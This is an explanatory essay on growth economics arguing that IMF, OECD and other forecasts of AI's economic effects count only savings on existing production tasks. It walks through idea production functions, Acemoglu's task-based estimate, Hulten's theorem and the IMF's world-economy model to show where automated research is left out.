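# The omission of automated research from institutional forecasts of AI and economic growth

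## How ideas enter the study of economic growth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), central banks and investment banks publish forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output, often over about ten years. Most of their economists treat AI as a cheaper way to do work that firms already do, such as answering customers or writing software. They rarely model AI doing research, the search for new products and methods. Yet in much of modern growth theory, incomes keep rising because of new ideas, and in some models, machines that do research make growth accelerate.

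### Total factor productivity

An economy can produce more by using more workers and machines, or by getting more out of the ones it has. Economists separate the two with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines, software), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that gives capital its weight. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of labour and capital combined. Doubling both K and L doubles output. Doubling A also doubles output, with no extra workers or machines. In growth rates the equation turns into a sum:

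growth of Y ≈ growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and TFP is what remains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has these figures for private businesses outside farming:

| Growth per year | 1987–2025 average | 2025 (preliminary) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 2.9% | 2.6% |
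| Capital | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Labour | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Capital and labour combined | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| TFP | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The 2025 figures imply a weight on capital of a little over a third. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of that year's growth, labour about 0.7 and TFP 0.8. These sum to 2.5 rather than 2.6 because of rounding.

TFP growth is the usual but rough measure of technical progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that it also reflects efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. The Bureau counts research and development (R&D) as capital, and R&D contributed 0.7 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input in 2024. Part of research's contribution to growth is therefore attributed to capital, and TFP captures mainly the benefits that spill over to other firms.

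### Why an idea differs from a machine

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model did not explain the rate at which technology improved. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes technology in that model as "falling from the sky". Later economists tried to explain technological progress within their models. The best-known attempt is Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), in which firms invest in new technology for profit. Romer described technology as a "nonrival, partially excludable good", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and that an inventor can keep some people, though rarely everyone, from using it, for instance through a patent.

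*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates the point with office work. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program needs to be written only once for all of them to use it.

A firm can double its output by building an identical factory with identical machines and hiring as many workers again. It does not need to invent the product a second time. Doubling capital and labour therefore doubles output, and if the design improves as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It also makes income per person depend on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. More researchers can therefore raise everyone's income, including in countries that do little research. Jones remarks that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas invented there.

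### The idea production function

Growth theorists write down the output of research much as they write down the output of factories. The idea production function gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and the ideas already found. In Jones's version, with a constant θ added for the general efficiency of research, it is

growth of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, the level of technology, which for simplicity is the same A as in the production function. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

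The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice the growth because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve; if β is 3, it cuts that growth to an eighth.

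Predictions about long-run growth depend heavily on whether β is zero. Romer's model in effect sets β to zero, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate for ever, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. Economists now call this approach semi-endogenous growth. Growth still comes from research, but ideas become harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research effort.

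The most cited evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity as growth from research divided by the number of researchers. In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the increase in research effort, since growth did not rise with it. The remaining factor of a little under 2 reflects slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

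Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in particular technologies. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones converts these findings into values of β, taking λ as 1:

| Field | Approximate β |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
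| US economy as a whole | 3 |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 |

β is low for chips despite an 18-fold rise in research effort because it measures the loss of research productivity per unit of progress, and chip density grew by about 35% a year for decades. Crop yields rose far more slowly, so a comparable loss of productivity in crop research implies a much larger β.

These estimates depend on an accurate count of researchers, and Jones suspects that the statistics undercount research. Most measured R&D is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of US workers, and the effort of starting a new kind of firm usually goes unrecorded. If unrecorded research has grown more slowly than recorded research, productivity has fallen less than the published estimates show.

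A different objection is that research may get harder within each line of work while new lines keep opening. Some growth models assume this. In them, researchers spread across a growing number of products, the number per product stays constant, and growth continues at a steady rate. The results of Bloom and colleagues count against these models, because research productivity also fell within individual products and firms. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorts 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics and finds that a typical topic expands, peaks and declines while the field's total output grows. Article counts, though, are weak evidence about productivity. There seems to be good evidence that β is above zero for the economy as a whole, but much weaker evidence for its exact size.

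### Why growth can be steady

Growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find, provided that research effort keeps growing. For example, if λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year, technology can grow steadily at 1% a year, because the term A^(−3) then shrinks by about 3% a year and offsets the growth in research effort. If technology grows faster than 1%, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort expands, so growth slows back towards 1%, and the reverse happens if it grows more slowly. In general, the steady growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of R.

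If the number of researchers were fixed instead, with β still at 3, growth that started at 1% a year would halve in about 33 years. It would keep falling after that, although technology would never stop improving.

In the long run, research effort can keep growing only if the population grows, since the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%. Long-run growth in a semi-endogenous model is therefore proportional to population growth. AI could change this, because if machines did research, research effort would no longer be limited by the number of people.

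The theory fits the historical record fairly well. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, credit it with explaining why growth sped up over the centuries when better technology allowed a larger population, and why it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. They acknowledge that the data for the distant past are disputed, and give some weight to rival explanations that emphasize institutions. Le Van and colleagues show that, in theory, an economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation if existing knowledge makes new discoveries difficult enough and old knowledge also becomes obsolete. They present the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory rather than as estimates.

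### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in its rate of growth. Suppose that in the example above, with technology growing at 1% a year, governments and firms suddenly double the number of researchers, and that number then continues to grow by 3% a year as before. The growth rate of technology jumps to 2%. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth drifts back towards 1%, falling halfway in about 14 years by Jones's calculation. Technology ends up 26% higher than it would have been but grows no faster than before, so the doubling has a level effect. It would have had a growth effect if growth had stayed at 2% permanently.

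The equation also shows how far technology would be above its old path at various dates:

| Time after the change | Level effect (researchers double once) | Growth effect (growth stays at 2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 8% | 10% |
| 50 years | 21% | 64% |
| In the long run | 26% | no limit |

After ten years, a level effect and a growth effect are hard to tell apart. A level effect can therefore matter a good deal to a ten-year forecast, even though its boost to growth eventually fades.

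US history is a larger example of the same point. Jones splits the roughly 2% annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s into its sources. Education supplied 0.5 percentage points, a rising share of people in work 0.2, and TFP 1.3. (Jones measures TFP in units that make it larger than the Bureau's figure.) Of the 1.3 points from TFP, about 0.3 came from better use of talent and other resources, 0.7 from a rising share of people in research, and 0.3 from population growth. Of all these sources, only population growth can continue to raise output per person indefinitely, so in theory more than 80% of growth over those decades came from level effects. Jones describes the split within TFP as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The growth rate of research effort and the contribution of each addition to it cannot be separated in the data, so Jones assumed the contribution and calculated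 the growth rate.

Economists who write about AI also use the phrase "explosive growth", which has two senses. The first is growth of world output above a threshold, by convention 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as world output more than 30% above its highest level in any previous year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. At 30% a year output doubles in under three years, whereas at 3% it takes more than twenty. The second sense, common in theory papers, is growth whose rate keeps rising. Constant growth of 35% a year would be explosive only in the first sense. Growth that kept rising from 2% to 2.1% to 2.2% and so on would be explosive in the second sense long before it reached the 30% threshold.

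### Two places for AI in the equations

AI can enter this framework through production, by letting firms make more of their existing products with the same workers. Forecasters can estimate that gain with Hulten's theorem, which multiplies a productivity gain in one activity by that activity's share of the economy. AI can also enter through research, by adding to R. New ideas then come faster and raise output, and some of the extra output can pay for more computers to do more research. This loop accelerates growth only if it is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

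Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) observed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that much economic research on AI had concentrated on the production of final goods. A forecaster can let AI change production, research, or both. Most institutional forecasts let it change only production, and the question is how much growth they miss.

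## The case for counting only production tasks

The best-known argument for counting only production tasks comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise US TFP by a total of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. US TFP has grown by about 0.9% a year since 1987. Economists at the IMF, the European Central Bank and the OECD have adapted his method, so its assumptions also affect their estimates.

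Acemoglu was responding to much larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs had predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. The McKinsey Global Institute thought that AI and other automation could add up to 1.5–3.4 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu instead calculated the gain from how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much it will save on that work.

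### A model made of tasks

In Acemoglu's model, the economy produces output through a range of tasks, each of which can be done by workers or by capital, including software. AI can raise productivity by taking over a task from workers (automation), doing part of a task so that workers have more time for the rest (task complementarity), improving work that machines already do (the "deepening" of automation), or creating new tasks.

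The 0.66% covers only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out deepening because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He grants that useful new tasks could add more to productivity than all the savings on old ones, but doubts that the AI industry is working towards them. "I don't think we know those yet," he says of such tasks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

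Productivity in this model depends on cost, so even an impressive machine may add very little. If software does a clerk's task for the same cost as the clerk, output does not change, but if it does the task for half the cost, the other half can be used elsewhere.

### From 20% of tasks to 0.66%

The calculation starts with exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. The ratings take into account software that developers could build on top of language models but had not yet built. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. He combines the tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its share of US wages. This gives an exposure of 20%, which he also uses as the exposed share of GDP.

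Many of these tasks would cost more to automate than to leave alone. To exclude them, Acemoglu uses a result on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision within ten years. Acemoglu applies that share to all exposed tasks, which leaves tasks that account for 4.6% of GDP.

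The size of the saving comes from two studies of people at work. Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer service staff at a real company, who resolved queries about 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%. This is a saving on labour, though, and labour is only part of the cost of a task. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers change the inputs, lists the labour share behind Acemoglu's figure as 53.5%. The saving on total cost is therefore 14.4%, and the whole estimate is one multiplication:

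TFP gain ≈ 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft gave a figure of 0.71%. Using a labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% accounts for the difference. It raises the saving on total cost to 15.4%, and 15.4% of 4.6% is 0.71%.

In a third experiment, Peng and colleagues found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed a standard assignment 55.8% faster. Acemoglu leaves it out of the average because he thinks gains that large are less likely to apply broadly. Including it, or allowing for further falls in the price of computing, raises the estimate to around 0.9%.

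Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66% may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and where success is easy to recognise. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has to learn mostly by imitating people. He supposes that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the others. The average gain is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80% of the original, which lowers 0.66% to 0.53%. He calls the assumptions behind this step speculative.

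GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest in response to higher productivity. If capital grows in proportion to TFP, GDP is 0.93–1.16% higher after ten years in Acemoglu's baseline. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the upper bound is about 1.4–1.56%. He warns that welfare rises by less than GDP because people have to consume less to pay for the investment.

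### Hulten's theorem and its limits

The multiplication rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 on translation, and AI makes translation 10% cheaper. The same translations now cost $4.50, which frees 50 cents' worth of labour and capital to make something else, so the economy can produce about 0.5% more. The gain is the activity's share of the economy (5%) times the saving (10%). A forecaster who knows these two numbers can ignore nearly everything else about the economy, including how easily customers switch between products.

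The theorem is exact only for very small changes. For large ones, the gain depends heavily on how customers respond. If translation became 90% cheaper, the same rule would give a gain of 4.5%. The true gain would be close to that, at 4.7%, if the economy needed no more translation per unit of output than before, but about 12% if people had ten times as much translated.

Acemoglu's inputs, a 14.4% saving on 4.6% of the economy, are small enough that even a strong response from customers would raise the gain only from 0.66% to about 0.72%.

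A more serious limit is that the calculation is static. It compares an economy without AI to the same economy with AI, and the ten-year horizon enters only through the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate by then, 23%. A feedback loop needs one year's result to become an input to the next, as the level of technology does in the idea production function. In Acemoglu's formula, TFP is only an output, so the result is a level effect however large the inputs are.

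If AI only made production cheaper, letting research budgets grow with GDP would still change little. If GDP and research spending both rose by 1%, and λ were 1, technology growth would rise from 1% a year to 1.01%. Acemoglu's omission becomes important when AI does the research itself, because research effort can then rise much faster than GDP.

### How scientists enter the calculation

Acemoglu mentions this possibility in a single sentence. He writes that AI could have "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science", and gives the examples of protein folding and of new crystal structures discovered by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He leaves such effects out because large advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", and adds that many current discussions focus on automation and task complementarity.

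The data still include scientists, since O*NET covers chemists and medical researchers as well as clerks. If AI can do most of the work of analysing a chemist's results, that task can count as exposed, and the chemist's wages help to determine the 20%. But the formula treats the gain as a saving on those wages, so an hour saved for a chemist counts as much as an hour saved for an accountant on the same pay. If the chemist uses the hour to find a new drug sooner, the calculation does not include the drug.

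Counting only production tasks limits how much research can contribute. Suppose that researchers earn 2% of all wages and that all their tasks are exposed to AI. With Acemoglu's figures for profitability and savings, AI in research would add less than 0.07% to TFP over the decade. Even if machines did all existing research at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 2%. Society would get the same research as before, and the former researchers could do other work.

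Treating research this way would be reasonable if an extra dollar of research were worth exactly a dollar to society. It would then make no difference, to a first approximation, whether the savings went into more research or more haircuts. Hulten's theorem assumes that market prices reflect social value in this way. For research they usually do not, because ideas are only partially excludable and some of their value goes to people who never paid for them. Researchers' share of wages therefore understates what additional research would contribute. The assumption also leaves out how one discovery makes later ones easier or harder, which the exponent β measures.

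### Why a careful forecaster might still leave research out

Acemoglu's method has the advantage that a critic can see which number to attack. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* follows the same approach but estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher values on all four inputs and get a TFP gain about ten times as large. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, have a fuller model with a separate component for innovation, but the multiplication gives a close approximation to their productivity results. The MIT Stone Center sets the figures side by side:

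| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

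Korinek and colleagues measure cost savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means that costs fall by about 55%. Multiplying their four extreme inputs gives 14.4%, only one percentage point above their model's result of 13.4%.

Acemoglu's low estimate of 0.66% thus comes mainly from his inputs. A forecaster who counts only production tasks can still predict a large gain. Anyone who thinks the estimate is too low can say which input is wrong and look for better evidence.

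Research is harder to handle this way. A forecaster would need values for λ and β, which are uncertain, and an estimate of how much AI adds to research effort. Small changes in such parameters can determine whether a model predicts steady or accelerating growth. Acemoglu could reasonably worry that a model with a research term would mainly reproduce its author's guess about that term.

The ten-year horizon also helps Acemoglu's case. A new drug commonly takes around a decade to reach patients after its discovery, and factories must be able to use a new material before it can affect output. AI could therefore transform parts of science by the early 2030s without much effect on GDP by 2034. This seems to me a better defence than the one Acemoglu gives, because it holds even if AI succeeds at science.

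Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take a similar position. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they expect long delays before it affects GDP, and consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. Their baseline is 4–5% a year. If growth without AI would be 2–3%, AI would add one to three percentage points every year, whereas Acemoglu's highest estimate for GDP is about 1.6% in total over a decade. One can accept their argument about delays and still think his estimate is far too low.

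Evidence from the first years of generative AI also favours caution. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has so far had little effect on aggregate productivity. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. These results count against forecasts of a rapid boom in production. They are weaker evidence about AI's effect on growth through research, because most ideas found in 2025 or 2026 would not yet have reached the products that statisticians measure.

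### Why one sentence is not enough

Acemoglu presents 0.66% as an upper bound, but it is at best a bound on the two channels he counts, and the title and abstract make it look like a bound on AI's whole effect. The omitted channels are not obviously minor. Electric motors and cheaper steel were among the most important technologies of their age, and they improved a great deal of work that machines already did, which in Acemoglu's terms is deepening. Research may matter even more, because it is the only channel that can build on its own results.

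Leaving research out is also an assumption, because it sets the effect of automated research on growth to zero. Zero might be the best guess for a ten-year forecast, but it needs an argument about how soon AI could do research and how long discoveries take to reach the economy. The 2024 paper gives a judgement about how soon AI could do research, but no evidence for it. I think this is the main weakness in the case, more than the choice of a simple model.

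The appeal to discipline is weaker because Acemoglu applies it unevenly. Part of his paper covers "bad" new tasks, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising. He draws on a study of Instagram and TikTok, which found that users would pay for access while others have it but would prefer that nobody had it. From this he calculates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%, though he calls the attempt very speculative. A similarly speculative estimate for research was possible in 2024, since growth theorists already had the equations, and readers could have judged its assumptions for themselves.

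The production inputs are also less certain than they look in the arithmetic. Acemoglu concedes that extending the 23% from computer vision to all other AI is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no alternative source. The two savings estimates come from tools of 2023 or earlier, and the baseline holds them fixed for a decade. These problems are reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they concern the production inputs and would remain if someone added research to the model.

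Disagreement about research is widespread among economists. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl open a chapter on AI and science by contrasting Acemoglu's view of growth with that of Jones. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) calls AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question and compares AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and then the boost to growth faded. The dynamo led to further inventions in many industries, and the microscope gave scientists a new way to make discoveries, so both had longer-lasting effects than the light bulb, the only one of the three that Acemoglu's formula can represent.

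### Acemoglu's later statements

According to Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article from MIT's business school, Acemoglu accepts that his estimate would be different if AI began to make new discoveries, such as new materials or drugs. His disagreement with the growth theorists is therefore partly about timing, a question that evidence could settle.

In 2026 he was still publicly cautious about AI's economic effects. In a February interview, Me, Myself, and AI's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), he argued that these effects depend on choices people make now, and that current incentives favour automation over new tasks for workers. In April he said that widespread automation would not happen in the next few years, according to Hemmadi's *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (2026). In early June he still expected only a modest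 boost to productivity, according to O’Donnell's *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims* (2026).

Some of Acemoglu's newer research suggests that his doubts go beyond timing. According to seongokryu's blog post *Impact of AI on Science Part 2*, Acemoglu and his co-authors warn that dependence on AI can erode a society's collective knowledge over time. If that effect were strong, including automated research in a forecast could lower the predicted growth.

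In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI, which the economist Joshua Gans answered and collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). One question begins with the areas of life that AI is supposed to transform, including science and productivity. In it, Acemoglu agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" while arguing for democratic control of the technology. He gives no estimate of growth with the remark.

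## What the institutions' documents say about research

Acemoglu at least explained why he left research out. Most economists at the large institutions treat it in one of four ways. Some exclude it openly because their model cannot represent it. Some leave it out without comment. Others assume that AI will raise productivity by a chosen amount each year, without asking how much of the rise comes from research. A few discuss automated research at some length but do not quantify it.

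The documents also differ in authority. Most of the numbers come from staff papers, which are not statements of the institution's views. Every IMF working paper carries a notice that its views do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, so it is misleading to report a working paper's result as "The IMF predicts that AI will raise productivity by 1%." The closest thing to an official IMF forecast is the *World Economic Outlook*, published twice a year with updates in between, but it too presents the views of the IMF's staff rather than those of its Executive Directors.

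### AI as spending in the official forecast

The IMF forecast in October 2026 that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). It assumed, among other things, that the boom in demand for AI would moderate. AI affects these figures mainly through firms' spending on chips, servers and data centres, which also raises exports from the countries that make the equipment.

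Spending of this kind can push growth well above forecasts. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* reports that South Korea's economy grew at an annualised rate of 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, when the IMF had projected 1.8%. Across the four leading exporters of AI hardware (South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand), growth was on average 4.4 percentage points above the IMF's projections. None of this requires AI to make anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre never proves useful.

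The IMF's economists have mostly treated productivity gains from AI as an upside risk. According to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (January 2026), AI could start to deliver on its promises and raise world activity by 0.3% that year, relative to the baseline. A moderate fall in the share prices of AI companies, together with tighter credit, would lower world growth by 0.4%. For the medium term, the January update gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The top of that range equals a 2024 estimate by IMF staff, which did not include faster discovery and assumed that AI would move workers between jobs, and income from labour to capital, about as much as earlier automation did.

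The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* has chapters on the general outlook, cost-of-living crises and corporate taxation. Its charts cover trade in AI equipment and countries' readiness for AI, but it has no chapter or box on AI and productivity. This omission hardly matters for growth in 2026 and 2027, because discoveries take so long to reach factories and hospitals that even a perfect model of research would produce nearly the same forecasts. It matters more for estimates that cover five years or more, which come from other documents.

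### Estimates that use the task formula

The clearest exclusion is in an IMF working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) apply Acemoglu's formula to 31 European countries and find that AI would raise TFP by about 1.1% in total over five years. They explain that the formula covers small improvements to existing work in an economy whose industries and tasks stay the same. They therefore call it "not suitable" for estimating larger and slower effects, such as the creation of new industries and "an acceleration in the rate of scientific discoveries".

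Misch and colleagues also shorten their forecast because of this limit, applying their result to five years, whereas Acemoglu applied his to ten. They do so because transformational effects could well arise after five years, and because the model assumes that AI's abilities and the share of tasks in which firms find it profitable stay constant, which is harder to believe over a decade. Their approach is a more careful way to leave research out than Acemoglu's, because the forecast ends roughly when they expect the omission to start mattering.

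Because the formula is static, the forecaster has to choose how long the change takes, and that choice affects the yearly rate. Misch and colleagues' total estimate for Europe is almost 60% larger than Acemoglu's for the United States, mostly because they assume that AI can do more. Their yearly rate is about three times as large, 0.22 percentage points against 0.07, and much of that difference comes from dividing the total by five years instead of ten.

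Misch and colleagues run 44 scenarios, built from published estimates of which tasks AI can do, and let adoption vary with local conditions. Wages matter most, because a firm gains more from saving an hour of expensive labour. In their preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2%, more than four times as much as Romania, and its gain could more than double if AI proves more capable. They also estimate that regulation could cut Europe's gain by over 30%, assuming that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy halve exposure wherever they apply. But AI does not speed up discovery in any of the 44 scenarios. The range of results therefore reflects only uncertainty about savings on existing work, though a reader could easily mistake it for all the uncertainty about AI.

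Several other well-known estimates share this structure. Antonin Bergeaud's paper for the European Central Bank's 2024 forum applies Acemoglu's formula to the euro area with some different inputs. Misch and colleagues report that his central estimate is a total gain of 2.9%, with countries ranging from about 1.5% in Ireland to 3.3% in Belgium. The paper is Bergeaud's own work, not a forecast by the bank.

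In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD extended the method and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Their model has many industries that buy from one another. If AI lowers the cost of legal work, for example, banks pay less for lawyers and can pass on the saving. A 2025 OECD paper on the G7 countries estimates gains in labour productivity of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

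Economists use the word "spillovers" both for these links between industries and for the help that one firm's discovery gives another firm's researchers. A bank that pays less for legal work gets a cheaper input once, whereas a new statistical method can help every later researcher who learns it and may lead to further methods. The OECD's model includes the first kind of spillover but has no equation in which existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge.

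Goldman Sachs's much larger estimate, a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years, also comes from savings on existing work. Briggs and Kodnani, the bank's economists, added up the time that AI could save in exposed jobs and the output of displaced workers who find new jobs. They expected AI to raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 1 point of TFP growth if capital receives a third of income. The forecast depends on AI continuing to improve and most firms adopting it, but not on AI making discoveries.

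The longest-range forecast comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated in 2025 that AI would leave US GDP and productivity 1.5% higher in 2035 than they would otherwise be, with the gain growing to almost 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. This is a level effect, meaning that the gain grows for a few decades and then flattens out as firms finish adopting AI for the tasks it suits. The delay between a discovery and its use may excuse leaving research out of a ten-year forecast, but not a fifty-year one, because a drug or material discovered in the 2030s would have time to spread through the whole economy, and researchers would have time to build on it several times over.

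### Productivity fed into a model of the world economy

IMF economists modeled the world as a whole in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). They used the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF), a large simulation of how regions trade, save, invest and set policy. In their version, each region has three sectors: goods and services that cross borders, those that do not, and an "AI-intensive" sector that includes pharmaceuticals, computers, telecommunications and finance.

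GIMF does not calculate how much AI raises productivity. The economists supply that number, and the model works out what follows from it. They start with a benchmark gain in one country and scale it for each region:

TFP gain in a region = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark country's preparedness × exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that AI affects more than the median occupation. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, regulation and innovation. Access is 1 where a region can buy AI technology freely, and 0.5 in a scenario where export restrictions hold poorer countries back. If a region has full access, is half as prepared as the United States and has 60% of its exposure, its productivity gain is 30% of the US gain (0.5 × 0.6). If the US gain is 4.3%, the region's is 1.3%.

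A second step divides each region's gain among its sectors according to their exposure. In the United States, exposure is 0.85 in the AI-intensive sector and 0.43 in the ordinary traded sector, so productivity rises about twice as much in the AI-intensive sector.

Inside the model, households and firms then respond. Some households see higher incomes coming and spend more at once, while others have no savings and spend whatever they earn. Firms borrow to invest, because capital has become more productive, and central banks raise interest rates a little to contain the extra demand. After ten years these are the results for the world:

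| | Low scenario | High scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in world TFP (assumed) | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Rise in world GDP (calculated) | 1.3% | nearly 4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP mainly because firms add capital. GIMF is used to calculate this extra growth, along with the effects on trade, inflation and exchange rates. The size of the productivity gain comes from earlier IMF work on the United Kingdom, which found a rise of 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years. Cerutti and colleagues explain that this work assumes labour's share of income will keep falling at the pace of past automation. The productivity estimate therefore reflects machines taking over existing work.

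To include research, the model would need an equation that makes TFP depend on research effort, and Cerutti and colleagues describe no such equation. Households choose how much to work and save, and firms choose how much to invest, but nobody chooses how much research to do. Higher output in the fifth year therefore pays for more buildings and machines in the sixth, but not for more research.

In the high scenario, world TFP is 1.8% above its old path after five years and 2.4% after ten, so three-quarters of the gain comes in the first half of the decade, and the annual boost falls from about 0.36 points to 0.12. A one-time rise in the level of productivity produces this kind of slowdown as adoption nears completion. With an idea feedback loop, the extra output of the early years would support more research and add to growth in the later ones, although the loop might be too weak to reverse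 the slowdown.

Drug companies, for example, receive some of the largest gains under this method because they belong to the AI-intensive sector. But the size of their gain depends on how many people in that sector have jobs exposed to AI, so it would be the same whether AI helped them find ten new drugs or none.

Cerutti and colleagues list the main simplifications of their analysis: a stylised labour market, uncertain patterns of adoption, broad sectors, no organisational obstacles and no inequality within countries. The analysis also leaves out AI's effect on research and innovation, but they do not list this. Their introduction does mention AI's promise of "stimulating innovation" and credits Aghion and Bunel with identifying a channel through idea generation. Their preparedness index also includes innovation, but as a factor that helps a country to adopt AI.

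### What finance ministers received in 2026

Both working papers appeared in April 2025 and were still in use in September 2026, when EU finance ministers met in Dublin. A background note for the meeting, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), cites Misch and colleagues' estimate of a productivity gain in Europe of around 1% over five years. For the world, it uses Cerutti and colleagues' high scenario, in which GDP rises by close to 4% over ten years.

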